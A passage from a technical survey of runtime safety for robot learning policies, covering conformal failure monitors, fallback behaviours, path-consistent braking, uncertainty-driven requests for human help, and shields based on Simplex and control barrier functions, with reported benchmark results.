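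This bound also holds for any score, but with a poor score the monitor stops many good runs. If the scores were random, the lowest of 30 failure peaks would be so low that the monitor would stop about 97% of good runs. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a driver warning system and a robotic grasping system, and in many set-ups fewer than 1% of the safe cases triggered an alarm.

The operator also has to label when each failure happened. In a run where the mug hits the glass, the novelty score may peak after the impact, when an alarm is too late. Only scores from while the robot could still have stopped in time should count towards the peak.

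The bound applies to each failure separately, so misses can still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to one driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. If new lamps in a warehouse cause one robot's monitor to miss a failure, the other robots' monitors may miss failures too. However, Luo and colleagues found that misses were not highly correlated on two driving datasets.

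An operator with recordings of both successes and failures can compute both thresholds. If the threshold from failures is at least as high as the one from successes, any value between them satisfies both bounds. If it is lower, the score doesn't separate good runs from bad ones well enough, and the operator has to give up one of the targets or find a better score.

### Four failure monitors

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced a monitor called Sentinel. Other monitors include FAIL-Detect, from Xu and colleagues; FIPER, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*; and SAFE, which uses a VLA's internal features. The four were tested on different robots and tasks, so the results below are not comparable with one another.

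| Monitor | Signal | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Inconsistency between successive chunks, plus a vision-language model's judgement of progress | 10 or 50 successful runs | Caught all 10 failures and stopped 1 of 10 successes when pushing a chair |
| FAIL-Detect | Novelty of the observation | Successful runs only | Balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware, using the best score for each test |
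| FIPER | Novelty of the observation and entropy of the sampled chunks | 10 or 50 successful runs | Caught 91% of failures and stopped 35% of successes over five tasks |
| SAFE | The VLA's internal features | Successful and failed runs on several tasks | AUROC of 0.78 on simulated tasks absent from its training data |

At each query, Sentinel samples many action chunks and measures how far their distribution has moved from the previous one over the time steps that both cover. It adds up these distances during the run. Comparing whole distributions avoids a false alarm when the policy has two good options. However, this consistency check can miss a robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place, because its actions remain consistent. It caught 44% of failures in tests where most were of this kind.

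The vision-language model covers this gap. It takes a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time remaining, and checks whether the robot is making progress. Adding it raised the share of failures caught to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when the robot has stalled but far too slow when it is about to hit a glass.

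Sentinel stops the robot if either part raises an alarm, so its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two parts' rates. Agia and colleagues set a 5% target for the chair task with only 10 successful runs, but the lowest rate the conformal method can guarantee with 10 runs is 1/11, or about 9%.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its signals exceed their thresholds, so the false-alarm bound for either signal also covers the combination. The bound does not apply to the result in the table, which used a separate threshold for each moment of the run. With thresholds set on peak scores, FIPER caught 59% of failures and stopped 13% of successful runs. The 13% is still above the targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%, probably because the tests included successful runs with altered objects and layouts.

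Requiring both signals prevents many false alarms in scenes that are new but harmless. However, it also means that FIPER raises no alarm if the policy confidently takes the low path towards the glass, because the entropy stays low even though the observation is unfamiliar. Raising an alarm on either signal would cover this case. With the peak-based thresholds, that version caught 93% of failures but also stopped 57% of successful runs.

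*SAFE* needs the most data. Its physical tests used 780 labelled runs, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. But it adds less than a millisecond per query and works on tasks it has no recordings of. On simulated tasks absent from the training data, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best simple distance between features. On the training tasks, the two were almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.81. Its threshold comes from successful runs of the training tasks, so the false-alarm bound does not extend to new tasks.

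Run length complicates all such results, because failing runs tend to last until the time limit. A score summed over the run can flag failures simply because they are long. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* tested summed scores and found that they detected failures late, mostly because of run length. FIPER instead sums scores only over a recent window.

### Early warnings for OpenVLA

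A score can also rank moments almost perfectly and still produce too many alarms. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 20 trials each. A black rectangle over part of the camera image reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. They then trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations to recognise the last steps before a failure.

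In failed runs with the rectangle, the classifier separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The variance of OpenVLA's actions under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. The classifier's AUROC was 0.689 when the camera image jittered instead.

Mahato and Ren describe these results as separation in hindsight. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the classifier may partly have recognised familiar episodes. An automatic rule also estimated when each failure occurred, and nobody checked its estimates.

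On unaltered images, the monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. The threshold was the 95th percentile of individual step scores, so about 5% of an episode's several hundred steps would exceed it by design, and two such steps in a row were enough to trigger a warning. A threshold based on peak scores would have prevented most of these warnings but might also have missed more failures. Some warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes even without a monitor.

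### A monitor that keeps learning after deployment

None of these monitors change after deployment, although the lighting, tasks and policy may. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on small physical arms. They replayed the recorded images through each VLA to recompute its internal features, then gave the runs to the monitor one at a time.

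Each sequence began with 15 runs of one task, 10 to train the monitor and 5 to set its threshold. After the remaining runs of that task, the sequence switched without notice to another task or another version of the policy. Each task had its own fine-tuned policy, so a change of task also changed the network that produced the features. The frozen monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.536, close to chance, after the switch.

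Moving the threshold cannot repair such a loss, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which the threshold does not change. If failed and successful runs have the same distribution of scores, any threshold stops the same share of both, so catching 90% of failures means also stopping 90% of successes. Recalibration helps when the scores shift but keep their order. For example, if new lamps raise every score by 0.2, raising the threshold by 0.2 restores the old performance.

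Jadhav and colleagues therefore change the ranking itself, in a method called SFF. A small network converts the VLA's features at each query $c$ into a list of 130 numbers, $z_c$. This network stays fixed, and only the weights $\theta$ of the last layer, which turn $z_c$ into a score, are refitted after each run. Apart from a very small extra penalty, the new weights minimise

$$\sum_{k \le e} \frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k} \sum_{c \in k} \big(y_k - \theta^\top z_c\big)^2 + a\,\lVert \theta - \bar\theta \rVert^2,$$

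where $e$ is the latest run, $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $n_k$ is its number of queries and $\bar\theta$ are the original weights. Dividing by $n_k$ gives long and short runs equal influence. The factor $\rho = 0.999$ makes old runs count slightly less. The last term keeps the weights near the original ones while outcomes are scarce. The solution has a closed form, and the monitor doesn't need to store any past runs.

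| VLA | Runs | Frozen monitor | Monitor retrained from scratch at the switch | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.666 |
| Average | 434 | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.656 |

SFF's average gain over the frozen monitor is 0.121, with a 95% interval of 0.077 to 0.162, but the gain takes time to appear. In the first ten runs after a switch, both monitors scored 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, SFF scored 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. The SFF monitor is thus least reliable just after a change, when the operator needs it most. For π0, the frozen monitor had ranked runs as badly before the switch as after it, so SFF improved a weak monitor rather than restoring a good one.

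An AUROC of 0.656 is still low, because it means a failed run outranks a successful run of the same task only about two times in three. To compute it, Jadhav and colleagues used only the scores up to the length of the task's shortest run. In one simulated test without this limit, an alarm based only on elapsed time flagged every failure at a false-alarm rate of 10%, even though elapsed time can't predict failure.

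SFF also adjusts its threshold $\tau$, but only after successful runs, because only those can contain false alarms. If the target is 10%, a false alarm raises $\tau$ by 0.045 and a successful run without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so the two balance when one successful run in ten triggers an alarm. Without assuming exchangeability, the overall false-alarm rate after $N$ successes is guaranteed to be within $21/N$ of the target. That is about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes, but 21 points after 100, which makes the guarantee almost useless for short deployments.

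In simulation, the false-alarm rate was 8–9% overall, but 19–37% when the light and the objects changed together. Adjusting the threshold after every run, including failed ones, made it far too high, and in one set of tasks the share of failures that triggered an alarm fell from 94% to 29%. There are no false-alarm rates for the physical arms, because five calibration runs are too few for a 10% target.

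SFF scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the frozen monitor in four of five simulated test suites. In one of the five, a plain novelty score did better than SFF, at 0.805 against 0.748. Learning also lowered SFF's score when nothing had changed. On the arms' original tasks, SFF averaged 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the frozen monitor and 0.68 for a version of SAFE.

The method depends on receiving the correct outcome of every run. When half the outcomes were missing, the AUROC on the physical runs fell by 0.06, which was half of the gain. If an alarm stops the robot, nobody can observe how the run would have ended, so a monitor in real use loses some of its training data. In simulation, stopping half of the flagged runs made little difference. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run SFF on a live robot.

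### What each fallback needs

An alarm makes the robot safer only if the fallback it triggers is less dangerous than continuing. Mahato and Ren tried ending the episode, sending a neutral command and repeating the previous action, and they note that these are not recovery controllers. Repeating the previous action keeps an arm moving if each action is a small movement relative to its current position.

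| Fallback | What it needs to be safe | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold still | A robot that is stable at rest, and no hazard that grows while it waits | A humanoid is in the middle of a step, or a pan is heating |
| Brake along the planned path | Enough clear path to stop | An obstacle is already within the stopping distance |
| Retreat | A clear way out and a load that can travel along it | A person is leaning on the arm, or hot oil could spill |
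| Hand over to a backup controller | A state from which the backup can recover, and working sensors | The alarm comes too late, or the backup relies on the same faulty position estimate |
| Ask a person | A safe state in which to wait, and someone who can answer | The danger develops faster than the answer arrives |

Holding still suits an arm bolted to a table, provided its motors or brakes can carry the load. A walking humanoid can fall if it holds still, because its body is often off balance between steps. Suppose its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor and 5 centimetres beyond the edge of the supporting foot when its joints lock. Gravity then carries the centre of mass to about 13 centimetres beyond the edge within half a second, and the robot falls. Its fallback has to be a balance controller that finishes the step, and the alarm must come while such a step is still possible.

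The safe fallback depends on what the robot is carrying. If it is holding a pan of hot oil over a flame, stopping lets the oil get hotter, and retreating quickly may spill it. The safest response is probably to carry the pan slowly and level to a heatproof surface chosen in advance. This takes several seconds of controlled movement, which requires a trustworthy controller and a clear route, and the robot may have neither if the alarm went off because the camera failed.

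If a person is leaning on the arm for support, the arm should stay firm, since retreating could make them fall. But if it has trapped someone's hand against the table, it should yield to relieve the pressure. The force sensors may measure a similar load in both cases, so an operator who expects such contact needs either another way to tell them apart, such as a camera with a view of the contact point, or a force limit low enough that the arm cannot injure a trapped hand.

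The robot will also use its fallback when nothing is wrong. With a 10% false-alarm rate, 1,000 good runs lead to about 100 fallbacks. If the fallback spills the coffee 2% of the time, the monitor causes about two spills in runs that would otherwise have been clean. Operators can estimate this harm in simulation by triggering the alarm at random moments, including the awkward ones just after the robot has lifted a load or shifted its weight.

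### Braking along the planned path

An emergency stop that halts each joint as fast as it can may pull the arm off its planned path, because some joints stop sooner than others. Path-consistent braking changes only the speed. Let $q(s)$ be the joint positions along the path and $s$ the distance travelled along it. The joint velocities are then

$$\dot q = q'(s)\,\dot s.$$

The controller reduces $\dot s$ to zero and leaves $q(s)$ unchanged, so the arm passes through the same positions more slowly and stops at one of them.

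This suits diffusion policies and other policies that output chunks, because each chunk already contains a path. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s and decelerating at 2 m/s² needs $0.5^2/(2 \times 2) = 0.0625$ metres, or about 6 centimetres, to stop. On its faster arms, π0 discards half of each chunk. At 0.5 m/s, that half covers another 25 centimetres, more than enough for braking.

Stopping on the path also helps the policy continue afterwards. If the arm swerves around a person's hand, it may end up in an unfamiliar position. An arm that has braked along the path is still in a position the policy planned to pass through. The pause may be unfamiliar, though, if the demonstrators never stopped halfway.

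Braking gives a guarantee only if the robot checks the stop before moving. Before each new section of path, the controller computes where the arm would be during that section and during a full stop at its end, and compares this with everywhere people and objects could reach in the same time. If the two don't overlap, the arm may execute the section. Otherwise it executes the stop that it checked in the previous cycle. The guarantee relies on correct positions, a maximum speed for people and a reliable estimate of braking performance. It doesn't depend on familiarity, so if those assumptions hold, it applies even in a scene unlike the training data.

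The check can ensure that the arm is stationary before anyone touches it, but it can't stop a person from walking into the arm. It also can't detect whether stopping is harmless, so the problems of the humanoid and the pan remain.

### When to ask a person, and what to ask

A robot can lack a good action because it doesn't know what the person wants or because its policy can't do the task. The person can resolve the first problem with a short answer, but the second requires someone to take control of the arm. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates these cases with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering.

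The robot samples ten candidates, each covering a whole phase of the task, such as grasping or placing. A learned world model predicts the camera images each candidate would lead to, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcome in words. The method then merges identical descriptions, adds the option "none of the above", and has a vision-language model assign a probability to each option.

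Conformal prediction then determines which options remain plausible. For each of 80 recorded runs, Yuan and colleagues found the lowest probability that the model had given to any correct option at any phase. This plays the same role as the peak score, because one bad moment decides the value for the whole run. For a target of 85%, the rank is $\lceil 81 \times 0.85 \rceil = 69$, so they sort the 80 values from highest to lowest and take the 69th as the cut-off. In deployment, the robot keeps every option with at least that probability:

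- If one action remains, the robot is confident and executes it.
- If several options remain, the instruction is ambiguous and the robot asks a question, such as which of two bins the person means.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the policy is incapable and the robot asks a person to guide the arm.

Vision-language models tend to be overconfident, which would make these sets unnecessarily large. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the person might mean, with a probability for each meaning, then rate the options under each one. If someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, the model has to consider that they may be left-handed, even if all ten candidates use the right-hand hole.

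The tests covered one simulated and two physical tasks, each with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. With ambiguous instructions, the robot succeeded in 35 of 60 trials, compared with 23 for a similar method without calibration or questions. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance. With clear instructions, the two methods were almost equal, at 43 and 42 successes, so the benefit came from asking about ambiguous instructions.

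When the policy could not do the task, Yuan and colleagues used the person's corrections to train a small additional network that adjusts the base policy's actions. This raised the totals to 43 successes with ambiguous instructions and 47 with clear ones. The new network changes which candidates the robot proposes, so they then recalibrated the method.

The method also needed less human help in the cup-moving task, where people intervened in 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched constantly and took over at will, and 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered requests for help. These figures count each question as one step, however long the person takes to answer.

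The 85% guarantee applies to the set of options, not to the physical result. The set contains all the correct options in at least 85% of cases similar to the calibration runs, provided that the predicted images and their descriptions are accurate. If the world model leaves out the glass, the description of the low path may read "the robot places the mug on the tray". The robot would then execute the path without asking anyone.

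## Shields that enforce explicit safety rules

A shield checks each action against a stated rule, such as "keep the mug at least 10 centimetres from the glass", whereas a novelty score measures how unfamiliar the action is. The shield rejects the low path, however often people demonstrated it, and permits a high enough arc. But a shield with only this rule would also let the robot throw the mug at the tray, which nobody demonstrated, as long as the mug stayed at least that far from the glass.

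### Obeying a rule now and being able to keep obeying it

A shield has to check that the robot can keep obeying a safety rule, as well as whether it obeys the rule now. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't stop in time. They therefore separate the states that satisfy the rule from a smaller safe set, in which the controller can keep satisfying the rule indefinitely.

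Suppose the arm carrying the mug again brakes at 2 m/s², so that it needs 9 centimetres to stop from 0.6 m/s. A mug approaching the glass at that speed from 15 centimetres away still satisfies the 10-centimetre rule, but even full braking would stop it only 6 centimetres from the glass, so a shield has to intervene earlier.

### Computing a shield from a rule and a model

For systems with a limited number of states, software can work out the safe set in advance. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. They construct the shield as follows:

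1. Write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
2. Write a simplified model that includes everything the tank could do.
3. Combine the two into a game. The environment picks the flows, and the controller opens or closes the valve.
4. Find all the states from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule whatever the environment does.
5. At run time, block any action that could lead out of those states.

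The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation, so it interferes as little as possible.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the tank to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the proof doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

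Their shield can also work through a ranked list of actions and execute the first safe one. A VLA's candidates, ranked by familiarity or by a verifier, could serve as this list. With the glass on the counter, the robot would execute the high arc if it was among the candidates. Otherwise, the shield would choose a safe action for the robot to execute.

Robot arms are harder to model than tanks. A seven-joint arm has $400^7$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$, states if the position and speed of each joint are each divided into 20 levels. A model of only the mug's distance and speed would be small, but it would have to allow for anything the omitted joints could do. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model automatically and demonstrates it in small grid worlds where an agent has to avoid lava or a pursuer.

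### Switching to a simple controller

The Simplex architecture does not need a model of the complicated controller. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The computer runs the fast one and checks its output, which is easy. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting.

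A robot can check whether a motor command would lead to a recoverable state, even though it often can't check whether the command is correct. A state is recoverable if a simple, verified controller could keep the robot safe from there. If the command would lead to an unrecoverable state, a monitor switches to the simple controller before the robot reaches it. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The aircraft should stay within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

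The monitor also needs a margin for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) bases this margin on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. For the mug moving at a steady 0.6 m/s, the simple controller could brake fully. The mug needs 10 centimetres to satisfy the rule, 9 to brake and 3 for movement between checks, which happen every 0.05 seconds. The monitor therefore applies the brakes at 22 centimetres. Path-consistent braking, described in the previous section, uses the same principle.

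The untrusted controller can even be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn in 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the simple controller in the traditional design keeps control permanently after a switch. That would end the robot's task at the first intervention. The paper's version returns control to the neural network when it is safe, and retrains the network to make further interventions less likely.

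### Changing the action as little as possible

A control barrier function allows gentler corrections than a switch. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes safety with a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. If the mug must stay at least 0.1 metres from the glass, then $h = d - 0.1$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres.

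To stay in the safe set, the robot only has to keep $h$ from falling when it reaches zero. The barrier condition also restricts the robot before that point, by limiting how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

The gain $\alpha$ is a positive number chosen by the engineer. To see why the condition is sufficient, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0.$$

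The product never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $h$ starts positive, it can approach zero but never cross it.

Let $v$ be the speed at which the mug approaches the glass, so that $\dot h = -v$. The condition becomes $v \le \alpha(d - 0.1)$. With the mug 0.3 metres from the glass and a gain of 2 per second, the limit is $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ m/s. The shield then finds the permitted command $u$ closest to the policy's command:

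$$u^\star = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha h(x),$$

where $x$ is the robot's state. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the policy requests 0.6 m/s, the robot moves at 0.4.

| Distance to the glass | $h$ | Highest approach speed | Speed executed for a request of 0.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
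| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0.10 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 m | −0.05 m | −0.1 m/s | retreat at 0.1 m/s |

The last row shows what happens if an error has already brought the mug too close. The same condition then makes it move away.

The limit applies only to motion towards the glass, so the mug can still move sideways or upwards at full speed. But if the policy keeps commanding a straight path into the glass, the mug slows down and stays in front of it, so the robot is safe but doesn't finish its task.

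### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the model of the robot's motion is correct. The example assumed that the arm can change speed instantly. With a gain of 10, the shield wouldn't slow a 0.6 m/s approach until the mug was 16 centimetres from the glass. An arm that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 9 centimetres to stop, so the mug would stop 7 centimetres from the glass, inside the forbidden zone. The engineer has to lower the gain or include the braking limit in the definition of $h$.

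The proof also assumes continuous control. At a gain of 2, a mug that starts 0.3 metres away is permitted to move at 0.4 m/s. Half a second at that speed without another check uses up its entire 20-centimetre margin, and with a higher gain the mug would overshoot it. A VLA's shield should therefore check each command just before execution rather than approve half a second of movement at once.

The guarantee depends on the robot perceiving the obstacles correctly. If its cameras place the glass 3 centimetres too far away, the mug can come within 7 centimetres of it while the computed $h$ stays positive. An operator who knows the error never exceeds 3 centimetres can restore the guarantee by requiring a gap of 13 centimetres, but the wider gap may leave no path across a crowded counter.

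A shield needs at least one permitted action in every situation. If someone pushes the glass towards the mug while a cabinet blocks the arm from backing away, there may be no command that satisfies every constraint.

Finally, a shield guards only against hazards its rules cover. A rule about distance doesn't stop the robot from tilting a full mug, and a shield that is allowed to rotate the gripper could even tilt the mug to increase that distance. Spills are hard to express as distances, which is one reason to learn a shield inside a world model, as the next section explains.

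### Finding obstacles with cameras

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a barrier shield for VLAs called AEGIS. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model receives the instruction and an image and names the most critical obstacle. An object detector locates it, and depth cameras convert that part of the image into points in space. Software discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors, keeps the largest cluster, and fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function measures how far apart the two ellipsoids are. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

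To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. Across 1,600 episodes, adding AEGIS to π0.5 raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because a robot that knocks over an obstacle may hide or displace the object it needs.

Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes, despite a theorem that the gripper will not hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system identifies the right obstacle and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Discarding a fifth of the points can leave part of the obstacle, such as a handle, outside the ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, position errors, discarded points and parts of the arm that the shield doesn't cover.

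Later shields cover more of the robot. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) divides the space around the arm into small cells and marks those that depth cameras show to be occupied. It then computes a smooth function that is zero on the obstacles' surfaces and positive in free space, and uses it as the barrier for points all over the arm. When the robot grasps something, it adds points around that object too, so the shield would also keep a held mug away from a glass. On SafeLIBERO, the shield raised the share of π0.5's runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. The guarantee holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is and the held object doesn't slip.

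*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a shield that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks an obstacle as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, the shield reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes and raised the safe success rate from 29.4% to 50.4%. A physical arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. The tracker updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, and an obstacle at the tested speed moves 12.5 millimetres between updates. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

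### Using the policy's attention to identify obstacles

A shield also has to identify the object the robot is supposed to touch. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Model Already Knows* that some of π0.5's attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which inputs influence one another, focus on the object the robot is about to approach. They chose one head after examining four episodes. At each step, their shield, KNOWS, treats the object with the most attention relative to its size as the target and every other object as an obstacle. If no object clearly ranks first, it treats them all as obstacles.

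Park, Zhang and colleagues compared KNOWS with a simpler shield that receives the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updates it. They also added obstacles that move for 1.5 seconds and then stop. These are averages over SafeLIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| Shield | Collisions, fixed obstacles | Safe success, fixed obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
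|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle position from the start only | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

With fixed obstacles, KNOWS does slightly worse than a shield with exact information. With moving obstacles, the shield that never updates is almost useless, while KNOWS works as well as it does with fixed ones. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, but finding the objects and computing the correction bring the total to 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available per step.

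KNOWS protects only the gripper, and Park, Zhang and colleagues describe its barrier as a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. Using the policy's attention also makes the shield less independent of the policy. Sha requires that faults in the complex component (here, the policy) cannot corrupt the simple one (the shield). But if π0.5 misunderstands an instruction and reaches for the glass, the attention head may mark the glass as the target, and KNOWS would then remove it from the list of obstacles.

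These systems also differ in what they do when no permitted action exists. KNOWS makes an emergency stop. Agarwal and Raghunathan's software executes the policy's original command, so the robot loses its protection in the most difficult situations. The shield in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) allows the robot to violate the distance rule at a penalty, so a solution always exists but may be unsafe. An operator should find out which of these a shield does before relying on it.

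### Corrections that lead into unfamiliar states

A shield can keep a robot safe but still cause its policy to fail. Hu and colleagues saw the AEGIS shield lift the arm over obstacles to heights that were rare in the training data, where the policy, π0.5, sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task. With AEGIS, success on SafeLIBERO's longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, although average success across the benchmark rose.

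In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion policies on three simulated tasks while a ball moved across the table. Without protection, the robot completed 91% of runs. With a barrier function, it completed 4%, because the corrections pushed it away from the demonstrated paths. With path-consistent braking, it completed 69% to 72%, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact.

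Braking works when the obstacle moves away, as a ball or a person's hand usually does. If a glass stands in the path, a robot that only brakes will wait in front of it indefinitely. The robot has to go around the glass, and its policy then has to continue from wherever the detour ends.

Corrections can also cause new violations. Even with an exact simulator, Bolla's filter made up to 7 episodes unsafe in each of its eight tests. A detour caused by the shield can also set off a novelty alarm, so the operator should set the alarm's threshold using successful runs that include some of the shield's interventions.

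One remedy that leaves the policy unchanged is to combine the barrier with a route that leads the robot back to its task after a detour. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents this method, which improved on AEGIS in collision avoidance, task success and safe success on SafeLIBERO.

### Demonstrations that prepare a policy for detours

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) change the training data instead. In their method, InteR-VLA, the shield handles collision avoidance, and the policy learns from demonstrations to finish the task from the places where the shield may push it.

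Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, $p_S$ the distribution that the robot encounters with the shield active, and $p_\nu$ the distribution in a set of more varied demonstrations. Huang and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by $\mathrm{TV}(q,r) = \int |q(s) - r(s)|\,ds$. If a share $\beta$ of the training data is varied, the triangle inequality gives

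$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu,\; p_S\big) \le (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{TV}(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p_\nu,p_S).$$

If the varied demonstrations are closer to $p_S$ than the ordinary ones are, a mixture of the two is also closer than the ordinary ones. Suppose every ordinary demonstration stays in the direct path, while the shielded robot spends 40% of its time there, 40% above it and 20% to one side. The ordinary demonstrations are then at a distance of $0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.2$ from $p_S$. Varied demonstrations that split their time 25%, 50% and 25% among these regions are at a distance of 0.3. A mixture of three parts varied data to one part ordinary data is at a distance of 0.075.

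This result is limited because it assumes that the varied demonstrations resemble the states the shield will produce, which nobody can check before deployment. It also treats $p_S$ as fixed, although retraining the policy changes where the robot goes. And a policy can still fail in states that its training data covers. The support for InteR-VLA therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

Huang and colleagues used a physical arm with two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. In every test, an obstacle blocked the shortest path. They trained π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.5, on 50 ordinary demonstrations of each task plus 150 more of one of these types:

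- **Ordinary:** the demonstrator takes the direct path, with obstacles present but not in the way.
- **Varied paths:** the demonstrator takes curved paths or passes to the left or right, with no obstacle blocking the way.
- **Avoidance:** an obstacle blocks the path, and the demonstrator goes over it or around either side.

The shield was the barrier function from AEGIS. These are the safe success rates over 20 trials each:

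| Task and policy | Ordinary, no shield | Ordinary, with shield | Varied paths, with shield | Avoidance, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the shield, the policies completed 30% to 70% of the tasks but hit the obstacle every time. With it, there were no collisions in the 240 trials in the table, but policies trained on ordinary demonstrations often couldn't finish. Training on demonstrations with varied paths raised safe successes from 2 to 28 of 40 for π0.5 and from 16 to 29 of 40 for GR00T N1.5, and either difference would rarely occur by chance. The best success rate was 90% (18 of 20 trials), with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

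Both types of varied data still beat ordinary data by at least 20 percentage points in every test where the obstacles had new sizes, shapes or positions. With two obstacles in the path, or one with an unfamiliar bent shape, both types reached at least 55%, while ordinary data reached 0% and 5% respectively.

Variety in the demonstrations mattered more than the amount of data. With the same number of demonstrations, success on the sponge task rose as the demonstrators used more ways around the obstacle. Obstacle avoidance also carried over between tasks. When π0.5 learned from 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, its safe success rate on the drawer was 65%, compared with 5% when all the data were ordinary.

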